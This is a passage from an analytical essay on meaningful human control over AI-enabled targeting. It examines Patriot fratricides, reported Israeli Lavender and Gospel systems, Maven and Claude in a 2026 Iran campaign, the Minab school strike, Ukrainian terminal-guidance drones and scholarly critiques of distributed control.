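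Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have failed to meet at least the second requirement, because they had almost no information from outside their battery.

### Successful intercepts and the missing failure rate

Accident studies begin with failures, so they can show how control breaks down but not how often. The same systems have also stopped real attacks. In the 2003 war, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces.

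Patriot's friendly-fire rate can be measured per engagement or per sortie. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The second figure is only a rough guide, since some flights never came near a battery and others passed several.

The two figures are compatible because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. In that war it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so a crew who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times in five. When attacks are rare, even software that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights can need a sceptical crew. In a mass attack, most alarms would be real,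 and doubting them would lead to more deaths.

None of these numbers measures how well people controlled the weapon. To measure that, investigators would also need to count the false alarms that crews rejected, which rarely lead to an inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses involving friendly aircraft in 1991 but gives no count.

Hesitation can also kill, as the attack on the USS Stark showed. Hawley accepts that ballistic missile defence is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step, and that operators who intervene too much during a mass attack could be overwhelmed. He supports highly automated defences if crews treat them as fallible and have the expertise to know when to doubt them.

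Patriot has also changed since 2003. The US Army said in 2004 that new hardware, software and procedures had already improved its performance. Instructors now teach crews to question the system's classifications, and commanders have added oversight of decisions to fire. These changes may have prevented further shootings, but the rest of the 2003 war provides no evidence either way, because the air force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, after the F/A-18 was lost, and they launched nothing more.

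In 2006 the army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post meant to give crews a better picture of the airspace. Hawley, whose team observed the test, reported that simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He thought the crews had been poorly prepared, so the test is weak evidence of what expert crews could do with the new equipment. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

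## Reports of AI-enabled targeting in recent wars

Investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootings could compare crews' memories with the data their computers had recorded. No government has published similar records of AI-enabled targeting in Gaza, Iran or Ukraine. Public knowledge comes from official statements, a few documents, some named witnesses, many more anonymous ones, and analysts' inferences from these sources.

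Senior officers who speak on the record have a reason to describe targeting procedures as orderly. Anonymous officers can describe secret work that nobody else will discuss, but readers cannot tell how typical their experience was. News outlets covering Gaza have often repeated claims from the same investigation, which adds no independent evidence for them.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed account of targeting software in Gaza is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. It relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. All the programs they described are targeting decision-support systems.

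The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings as targets, while Lavender marks people. The Conversation repeats a former intelligence officer's earlier statement to the same outlets that the Gospel amounted to "a mass assassination factory". According to Common Dreams, the Gospel reportedly marks dozens of buildings and other structures a day. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list comes home, often to their family.

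According to the officers, as summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many suspicious characteristics they matched. A high score made someone a potential target, and the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers, so the software may have treated the habits of rescue crews as signs of militancy.

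The officers put Lavender's accuracy at 90%. Abraham reports that this figure came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). The source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the target was male.

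If these figures are right, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 errors. A check limited to confirming that the target is male can catch an error only when the software has marked a woman. If, for example, women made up one in twenty of the wrong entries, the check would remove only 185 names and leave about 3,500 errors.

The calculation is uncertain because nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, and the 20 seconds is one officer's figure, not an average. The 90% figure also refers to whether people had links to Hamas. Someone can have such a link without being a lawful target, so the share of legal errors could have been higher than 10%.

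All the main figures about Lavender come from anonymous witnesses in one investigation, and Fortune said it could not verify them. White House spokesman John Kirby told CNN, in remarks carried by Dawn, that the American government had not verified the report either. The witnesses were officers describing their own conduct in unflattering terms, which makes it less likely that they invented it. Their accounts don't establish how other units worked, or for how long.

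### What the Israeli military answered

The Israeli military rejected the account. Its reply to the investigation appears in the AI Incident Database, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes another statement the military gave to the Guardian.

| Point in dispute | The military's answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI marks people as militants | It uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one | Whether any program gives people scores, whatever the military calls it |
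| What Lavender is | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of terrorist organisations | How people get into the database |
| The list of 37,000 | It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack | How officers used it in practice |
| Checks by people | Directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions | How long they took, and how often they refused |
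| Harm to civilians | Strikes follow the rules on proportionality and precautions, with a separate assessment for each | What the assessments contained |
| Mistakes | Exceptional incidents undergo thorough examination | How many there were, and what the examinations found |

This is partly a dispute about words. A database that combines phone records, addresses and group memberships and lists the closest matches first could fit both descriptions. The military would call it a tool for analysts, and Abraham's sources would say it produced a kill list.

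The conflict over human review is more serious, but both accounts could still be true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. As with the American directive, the written procedure is poor evidence of how a tired analyst reviewed a long list.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, also says that such a model will inevitably make occasional mistakes, and that there has been no indication that anyone corrects it while it is in use. If nobody does, the software would learn nothing from an error that gets past the analyst, and it could make the same mistake about the next person with a similar pattern of calls. But the system is secret, so the lack of public signs of correction is only weak evidence that none takes place.

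### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The American system is better documented. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, ran the American operations against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. The total had passed 5,500 by 11 March.

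These figures count targets hit, whether or not software proposed them. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude, working inside the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, a stronger claim than the official figure supports. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), citing more than a dozen anonymous sources, reports that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But it also reports that many locations came from Israeli intelligence and that the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades. Nobody has published how many of the first 1,000 targets Maven found by itself.

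The best public description of the software is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen. It draws on unpublished documentation from Palantir, which builds the system, public demonstrations, and Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, which contains interviews with people who worked on it. Image-recognition models analyze video from drones and satellites and draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select the box, see which aircraft or other weapons are available, compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all on one screen.

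Claude is only one component of the targeting process, and Defense One (2026) warned against treating it as the system that ran the targeting. Language models let staff query the data in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. The Pentagon had ordered Claude's removal just before the war, during a dispute over contract terms. No public document shows what Claude produced for any particular strike.

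Mande and Allen write that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Their evidence is much stronger for the speed than for the quality. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's rapid targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. The comparison covers output but not the rate of wrong targets for either group.

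Even the gain in speed is uncertain. According to CSIS, 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper described the operation as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which American forces carried out without Maven. The two comparisons may measure different things, but the tenfold figure is not settled.

### What the Pentagon says people reviewed

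In a video released on 11 March, Cooper said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, DefenseScoop reported. At a Pentagon briefing in April, he said "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

These are official statements, and no public evidence contradicts them. They specify who decides, but not how long the decision takes, what evidence the person sees or how often that person refuses. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that a three-star commander normally approves each target, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. The official was describing the usual procedure, not what happened on a particular night.

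Critics doubt that the reviewers had enough time. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that operators have very little time to check the intelligence and that mistakes will follow. Feldstein spoke on the record and knows the field, but he did not observe the reviews and is inferring this from the pace of the strikes.

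### A thousand targets at twenty seconds each

No source says that Americans spent 20 seconds on each target in Iran. Still, the figure from Gaza is useful for working out how much a short review would slow a campaign of that size:

1,000 targets × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

One officer could therefore approve all of the first day's targets in less than a shift, and 20 officers could do it in 17 minutes. An army could have a person approve every target and lose almost no speed. So although a person approved each of the 1,000 strikes in a day, the review may have been very careless.

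It is also compatible with careful review, because the time available depends on how many people share the work. The table assumes that reviewers work one eight-hour shift, have no other duties and divide 1,000 targets among themselves, with one reviewer per target.

| Reviewers | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 seconds |
| 20 | 9.6 minutes |
| 200 | 1.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 8 hours |

Earlier analysis matters as much as the number of reviewers. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that nothing has changed at a radar station that analysts have studied for months, but it is not enough to establish who a stranger is. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. By 11 March they had together hit about 8,900 targets. If the preparation took 5,000 hours, a figure assumed here for illustration, each target got 34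 minutes on average. Some of the targets will have emerged only after the fighting started, but the calculation shows that "thousands of hours" could still leave little time for each one.

Supporters of Maven reasonably argue that software frees people to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, each analyst would have 33 times as long for analysis. But if 20 people now produce the same output as 2,000 did, each handles 100 times as many targets and has about a third as much time to analyse each one. Cukor probably did not mean his percentages literally, and many of the 2,000 must have had other jobs. Even so, commanders decide whether to use the time saved for better checks or for more targets.

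A long review can also fail if the target folder is out of date. An officer might spend an hour on a folder that describes a naval building and approve the target for sound reasons, even though the building has been a school for ten years.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. At the Geneva talks, campaigners cited the strike as a warning about AI-enabled targeting.

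The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Washington Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A preliminary American inquiry reached the same conclusion, according to anonymous officials. The Pentagon has acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

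The school building was once part of that base. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, the building had three public entrances and a sports field, and its walls were blue and pink. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as a military target when it passed the information to Central Command, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings.

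Later reports describe missed chances to correct the label. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the systems did not exchange data and the note went unseen. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Three other people told the Washington Post that older targets may not have had a fresh review, given the speed and size of the operation. These accounts all come from anonymous sources, but several newsrooms obtained them separately and they are consistent with one another.

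A United Nations fact-finding mission has published the most formal assessment so far. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that there are "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This is a lower standard than a criminal court would need. The mission found that the attackers aimed at the school building itself, rather than hitting it by missing a target next door. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and found recklessness, meaning that the attackers took an unjustified risk, not that they knew children were inside.

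### Whether AI played a part in the strike

AI almost certainly did not create the wrong label, because the building had become separate from the base by 2016, before the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017. People seem to have classified the site correctly while it was military, and nobody updated the entry.

Software may still have helped turn an old database entry into a target on the first day. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not confirmed this, and Central Command declined to discuss any role for AI while the investigation continued.

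Other evidence suggests that the software was not at fault. The internal inquiry reportedly denied that the technology had caused the misidentification, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said that a fixed site like this would have been chosen in advance from intelligence and satellite images, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. A former senior official likewise told the Washington Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. Both accounts describe how the military usually works, so they make an AI error less likely but do not rule one out.

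By November, O'Connor had listed "an over-reliance on AI" among the causes that media reports had attributed to officials, alongside outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. This need not contradict the inquiry, since Maven could have copied the agency's label accurately and staff could still have trusted the resulting list too much because a sophisticated system had produced it. To tell whether that happened, investigators would need to know whether the screen showed the date of the last check and whether anyone opened the folder behind the entry.

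The pace of the campaign is another possible link. If planners could have prepared only 100 targets for the first day, a secondary building beside a naval base might not have been among them. This is speculation, and American forces hit hundreds of targets a day in earlier wars without this software.

The public evidence therefore shows a failure to verify the target, but it does not show that AI caused that failure. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Normal procedure makes this likely, but nobody outside the inquiry knows who that person was. If a commander approved the school as a target from a folder that listed it as a military building, the commander made a real decision and had the authority to refuse, but lacked the accurate information that Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre both count as part of control.

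The strike also counts against the view that rushed approvals are the main danger. The school was hit on the first day of the war, when staff had had more time to prepare than at any later point. An extra minute for approval would probably not have helped, but a recent photograph might have, since a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

Software could have made that check by comparing new images with old entries and flagging the differences. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster. Human Rights Watch argued in March that the law required all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant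 to hit a school.

### Ukrainian drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, some small attack drones now carry software that can finish an attack without the operator's control. An operator flies the drone by watching its video, but jamming or a hill can cut the radio link in the last few hundred metres. If the operator has marked a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to that part of the image and keeps steering the drone towards it after the video is lost.

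Before the link fails, the operator decides which object to attack, whether it is military, whether civilians are too close and when to hand over to the software. Once the link fails, the operator cannot call off the attack. A drone 400 metres from its target and flying at 20 metres a second takes 20 seconds to arrive, and in that time a soldier could surrender or a civilian car could pull up. The tracker might also switch to a similar vehicle nearby. But the operator still knows far more about what the drone will hit than a commander who launches a Harpy, because the drone, unlike the Harpy, does not search for targets.

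The main legal and practical question is what the drone does if it loses sight of the vehicle. If it can only crash or destroy itself, a person chose the target, and the drone probably falls outside the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon. If it can look for another vehicle, it meets that definition. The 2012 American directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons from doing this, but the current version omits the rule.

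The people who build drones are the most useful source of evidence on wider autonomy in 2026. For *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) interviewed Ukrainian manufacturers soon after the strike on Minab. One developer, Matviyuk, told her that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. According to the copy of the article published by Air Force Times, Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company she spoke to left the final decision to strike with a person because the risk to civilians was too high.

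These sources are named and have direct knowledge of their products. They also have a commercial interest, though a firm trying to impress buyers would have little reason to admit that its software misses most targets. Their figure measures how often the software misses targets, not how often it attacks the wrong ones, and a drone that overlooks a hidden tank may be harmless to civilians. The firms' statements about design also cannot show how frontline units use the drones or what Russian manufacturers allow.

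The article compares this with Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models are probably more accurate. The data also has little bearing on Minab, where the problem was not that software misidentified an object in an image.

Both sides benefit from drones that can finish an attack after jamming, and this incentive may eventually matter more than accuracy. The next step would be to let a drone search for targets when its link fails early, which would require no new hardware if the camera and computer are already on board. An inspector examining a captured drone might therefore be unable to tell whether its crew had let it search or only finish an attack.

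### What secrecy keeps from the public

The Pentagon published its Vincennes inquiry in the same year as the shooting. It began an independent investigation of the Minab strike in March 2026, and investigators interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

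Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew what Maven looks for could hide from it. But neither the American nor the Israeli military has published even figures from its recent wars that would reveal little about its methods, such as how many proposals officers refused, how many they refused for legal reasons and how long they spent on each proposal. A refusal rate of one in 1,000 could mean that the software was excellent or that nobody was checking, so these figures would be useful only alongside a count of mistaken strikes.

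That count may not exist even in secret. Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the tools were right, because an army that does not assess the effects of its strikes cannot tell whether they are making things better or worse. Outsiders learned of Minab because parents were standing at the gate and Airwars could collect 157 names. If a strike kills one family in a house that software had marked, and the army records the dead as militants, there may be no evidence to show later that the target was wrong.

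## Whether complexity makes full human control impossible

Better records or a recent photograph might have saved the school in Minab. Some scholars doubt that such remedies can secure human control in general, because they think nobody can control a complex weapon system from outside it. Most of them work in or near science and technology studies (STS), which studies how technology and social practice shape each other. They make several separate claims, based on different kinds of evidence, and only some of these scholars say that anything is impossible.

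### People and machines acting together

In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber describe agency, the capacity to act, as something that particular combinations of people and machines produce. People usually think of it as something a person or a machine has.

Suppose Maven draws a yellow box around a vehicle. An officer can order an attack from the same screen, but would have to phone someone to learn what the place looked like last week. If the screen also showed last week's image, the officer might notice that the vehicle is a bus that parks there every day. The added image would let the same officer, using the same recognition software, do something they couldn't do before. Suchman and Weber therefore want to study the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the people, machines, rules and organisations that together produce an outcome.

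*Kill Chain*, an Artificial Bureaucracy essay on the Iran war, complains that within days of the strike on a school in Minab, the public debate was about whether Claude had selected the school, while nobody was arguing about Maven, the system the targeting ran on.

Suchman and Weber argue that people remain responsible even though human and machine agency are inseparable in practice. In the opening of their chapter, which the blog Geographical Imaginations reproduced in *Crossing the line*, they insist on "the necessity of delineating human agency and responsibility". Similarly, a court can hold a driver responsible for a crash even though the car, the road and a broken street lamp also played a part.

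Experiments can show whether a proposal about what to study is useful, though they cannot refute it. The missile-planning test described earlier gives this proposal some support, since the same students made more mistakes when a display ranked the wrong option first. The result is also encouraging for human control, because designers can change a display. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes distributed agency as a spectrum, on which some ways of working leave people more room to choose than others.

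### What a system can show as a target

The accuracy of a strike can mean that the weapon hit what its user aimed at, or that the user aimed at the right thing. Suchman argues in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that armed forces use evidence of accurate hits to defend their choice of targets. Better missile guidance cannot establish who is a lawful target. In Minab, the missiles seem to have hit the building the attackers chose, which was a school.

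Suchman's deeper objection is to how military staff imagine the search for targets. She quotes Letitia Long, who in 2013 ran the American agency that analyses satellite images. Long compared intelligence work to looking in an ocean "for an object that might or might not be a fish". The comparison implies that the object already is or isn't a fish and that enough data will reveal which. But whether a man digging beside a road at night is "a threat" depends partly on what the watchers already count as threatening, and more video of the digging will not settle what should count.

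*Imaginaries of omniscience* (Suchman, 2022) traces this way of thinking to the Cold War. In Operation Igloo White, American forces placed sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route, and tried to direct the bombing from a computer centre in Thailand. The historian Paul Edwards found that official claims of success differed widely from independent observers' reports. Suchman sees the same hope in the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), the American pilot John Boyd's model of combat decisions, which armed forces still use. In her reading, the model treats ambiguity on the ground as noise that hides a clear signal.

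The political scientist Jon Lindsay served with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. According to Suchman, he found that the unit's targeting process reinforced its narrow view of the area and its preference for raids. His first-hand account covers only one unit, but it supports the claim that an organisation can keep finding the kind of target it is set up to find.

Software adds choices, such as where to set the threshold for marking a vehicle. Whoever sets it decides part of the result before an officer reviews the images. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles appear in a set of images and 20 of them are rocket launchers. With a low threshold, a program might mark 19 launchers and 80 other vehicles. With a high threshold, it might mark 12 launchers and 4 other vehicles. An officer who reviews the 99 marked vehicles has 80 false alarms to catch. An officer who reviews only 16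 has an easier job, but will probably never look at the remaining eight launchers.

Hälterlein and Weber make this point in *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* (2024) and call the choice of threshold arbitrary, but it need not be. If a commander decides that attacking a bus is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, engineers can set the threshold to match. People can also inspect and change the threshold, so it can help them keep control as well as cause them to lose it.

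In a 2016 briefing paper for the Geneva talks, and again in her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Suchman argues that no weapon can lawfully select human targets by itself. Her claim is about the limits of machines rather than the limits of human control. The law of war defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which a programmer could not turn into a recognition algorithm. It also expects soldiers to use judgement when applying the rule to situations nobody foresaw. She calls lawful autonomy of this kind an unsolved problem at best, and she thinks it is unsolvable.

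The evidence shows that the problem is unsolved more convincingly than it shows that the problem can't be solved. The argument for impossibility rests partly on the claim that machines need unambiguous rules, but models now do many tasks for which nobody could write such rules. Suchman replies that learning systems still depend on the data people gave them. This dependence is a serious difficulty for a weapon, because opponents deliberately behave in ways the data did not contain, and no army can stage thousands of real surrenders. It is a reason to doubt a particular system until someone has tested it, but it doesn't prove that every future system will fail.

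### Moral judgement at machine speed

The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more concerned with what happens to the person. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she describes three limits on moral agency:

- **Cognitive.** People have a slow, deliberate way of reasoning and a fast, automatic one. Computers that work quickly encourage the fast one, which tends to ignore doubt and missing evidence.
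- **Epistemic.** The software considers only what someone has turned into data, and its users often cannot tell how it reached a result.
- **Temporal.** When a system works in seconds, people have no time to deliberate. A stream of recommended actions also makes waiting feel like a failure.

One of her examples illustrates the epistemic limit. If a human commander keeps ordering attacks that fall mostly on people with darker skin, an operator who knows the commander's history may recognise prejudice and object. If software does the same because of its training data, the operator has no comparable knowledge and may see nothing wrong.

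Schwarz accepts that training and long experience might overcome the cognitive limit. But software needs frequent updates, so an operator who has learned where a system fails may find that the next version fails elsewhere. This problem hardly arises with a rifle, and it makes better crew training harder to achieve.

Her most ambitious claim is that people will lose the ability to make moral decisions if they stop making them. The experiments on automation bias support the claim that people defer to machines on a given day, but they do not show that moral skill declines over months or years. Showing that would require testing the same staff repeatedly. The stress disorders she mentions among some drone operators count slightly against her claim, because they suggest that at least some people are still troubled by killing through a screen.

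Schwarz builds on the same theory of responsibility as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but is less hopeful. She asks whether people can keep the control needed for a morally meaningful decision and answers "I am doubtful", though she adds that meaningful human control is still useful as a legal concept. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), she had already warned readers not to confuse satisfying a legal standard with being a moral agent.

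Schwarz's recent statements are bleaker. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she writes that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" from a military world built on AI, and she fears the same may happen in public life. She also told Computer Weekly that war is "not an engineering problem". Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, also worries about morality under pressure from machines, but opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's view that people who delegate a responsibility still have it. The two positions are compatible, since a person can remain answerable for a decision even when the system makes it very hard to decide well.

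### A pilot who cannot see the target

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof interviewed or spoke with more than 50 practitioners and observed exercises to study how armed forces choose targets. Her 2018 post on the ICRC's blog describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a folder with the coordinates, a description of the compound, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. The pilot flies within the bomb's range of the compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain, without seeing it. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any point.

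Before this pilot releases the bomb, other people have studied the compound, checked its legal status and estimated the harm. Someone who looks only at the cockpit would miss that work and might compare the pilot to a person who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up. Ekelhof argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that control is distributed across the targeting cycle, and that it makes more sense to ask how the organisation controls its critical decisions than whether the pilot controls the bomb.

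Her account is good evidence that ordinary targeting does not depend on one person who understands everything, but it doesn't show that dividing the work succeeds. The pilot has to trust the folder, which can be wrong, as the entry for the school in Minab was. Distributed control works only if information reaches the person who needs it, which did not happen in Afghanistan in February 2010.

### The Uruzgan air strike

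On 21 February 2010, two American helicopters fired on three vehicles near a mountain pass in southern Afghanistan. The vehicles carried only civilians, including students, shopkeepers, men looking for work and families with children. Most were Hazaras, a persecuted minority, travelling together for safety. Twelve survivors went to military hospitals, and the US Army later paid compensation for 23 dead.

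A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for hours while American special forces and Afghan troops operated in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. No autonomous weapon or targeting software was involved. In *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the events from the military inquiry. The table combines his account with press reports of the inquiry's findings.

| People involved | Where they were | What they did |
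|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Nevada | Watched the video and described the vehicles to the troops' air controller |
| Video analysts ("screeners") | Florida | Told the crew what they thought the video showed, often without a firm conclusion |
| Air controller | With the special forces near Khod | Passed information between the aircraft and the ground commander |
| Ground force commander | With the special forces near Khod | Cleared the helicopters to attack |
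| Helicopter crews | Near the convoy | Fired |
| Two command posts | Elsewhere in Afghanistan | Failed to give the commander evidence and analysis that the vehicles were no threat |

Major General Timothy McHale led the inquiry. In the transcript of the Predator crew's conversations, one of his investigators found 19 passages in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm the vehicles as a target. In 13 passages they altered the screeners' assessments to fit that view. Whenever someone described the vehicles as anything else, the investigator said, "there is pushback". The inquiry found the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

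The crew's squadron commander objected that the air controller on the ground had been "leaning extremely far forward" before the crew joined in. Gregory thinks both sides were partly right. Others had already decided to see the vehicles as a threat when the crew began watching, but the crew strengthened that impression and never questioned it. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* likewise attributes the strike to a series of failures by the command posts combined with the crew's reports.

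The case illustrates most of the critics' claims. The outcome came from several groups on two continents, not from a single machine or person. The category "threat formation" shaped what people saw in the video. Suchman cites the scholar Lauren Wilcox, who wrote of this strike that sharper vision is unlikely to prevent mistakes when the watchers already feel that the people on the screen are dangerous.

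But the strike fits poorly with the claim about speed, because the crew had watched for hours. People can misjudge a target together even when a machine does not speed up their decisions. Distributed agency also did not prevent an investigator from assigning responsibility. McHale recommended reprimands or admonishments for three commanders and three staff officers, and General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces, punished six officers.

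Someone could also have foreseen the mistake. The screeners had doubts, and the command posts had access to better analysis. If someone had passed the screeners' doubts on to the ground commander unaltered, he might have waited. This is a guess, but it concerns how particular people communicated, which an army can fix.

### The argument in five steps

None of these scholars sets out a formal proof, but their claims can be combined into one:

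1. The outcome of an attack arises from many interacting people, machines and rules.
2. Nobody can foresee or steer all of these interactions.
3. The system also shapes the judgement of the people who are meant to check it.
4. Full control requires complete foresight and a judgement that the system has not shaped.
5. Therefore nobody has full control over the attack.

The argument is valid, which means that anyone who accepts the first four statements must accept the conclusion. Its premises have very different support.

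| Premise | Main support | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Many parts interact | Observation: the F-16 mission, the Uruzgan and Patriot inquiries | Hardly any |
| Nobody can foresee or steer all the interactions | Observation of accidents, and normal accident theory | Almost any activity would meet this description |
| The system shapes the judgement meant to check it | Experiments and inquiries | The size of the effect varies greatly |
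| Full control requires complete foresight and independent judgement | A definition | People can choose another definition |

The premise about judgement is the most interesting because research can measure it. In the experiments described earlier, cadets seldom switched to wrong advice and online volunteers often deferred to a robot, but neither group always followed the machine. A reviewer influenced by the system is still a useful check on it if they catch most of its errors.

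The fourth premise defines independence so strictly that any influence destroys it. By that standard, nobody has ever judged independently. Officers, for example, learn what a threat looks like from instructors, colleagues and earlier wars. The conclusion that people lack full control over complex weapons depends largely on this definition. It is true, but no soldier with a rifle meets the standard either, so it reveals little about complex weapons in particular.

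### Whether meaningful control has to be full

The argument that nobody has meaningful control because nobody has full control depends on a further premise, that control must be full to be meaningful. Almost none of the accounts compared earlier include this premise, and Article 36 explicitly treats control as a matter of degree.

ICRAC's 2014 demand for full awareness of the target area comes closest to requiring full human control. The argument that complexity makes such control impossible defeats that demand if "full" means complete. Suchman and Schwarz both belong to ICRAC, as Schwarz mentions in her written evidence to the British Parliament, so their own organisation put forward the standard that their work threatens most.

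Hälterlein and Weber argue that complex weapons fail even a modest standard of human control, which lets them avoid the problem of definition. Theirs is the clearest claim of impossibility among these authors. Their example is the Future Combat Air System, a European project to link a new fighter, drones and other weapons from around 2040. A German working group wants to keep the system under the control of an informed and accountable operator, and engineers have built a demonstration of the screen such an operator might use.

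In one scenario the operator looks for enemy air defences. The software marks a vehicle as a Russian SA-22 missile system with a probability of 83%, and puts red squares around two details labelled "cannon" and "radar". The operator can click buttons to review or investigate. Hälterlein and Weber argue that if operators check everything, they lose most of the speed that justified the software, and if they don't, they have to trust it. They conclude that meaningful human control of such systems "is not possible" unless armed forces give up the benefits of speed, and they doubt that even this would be enough.

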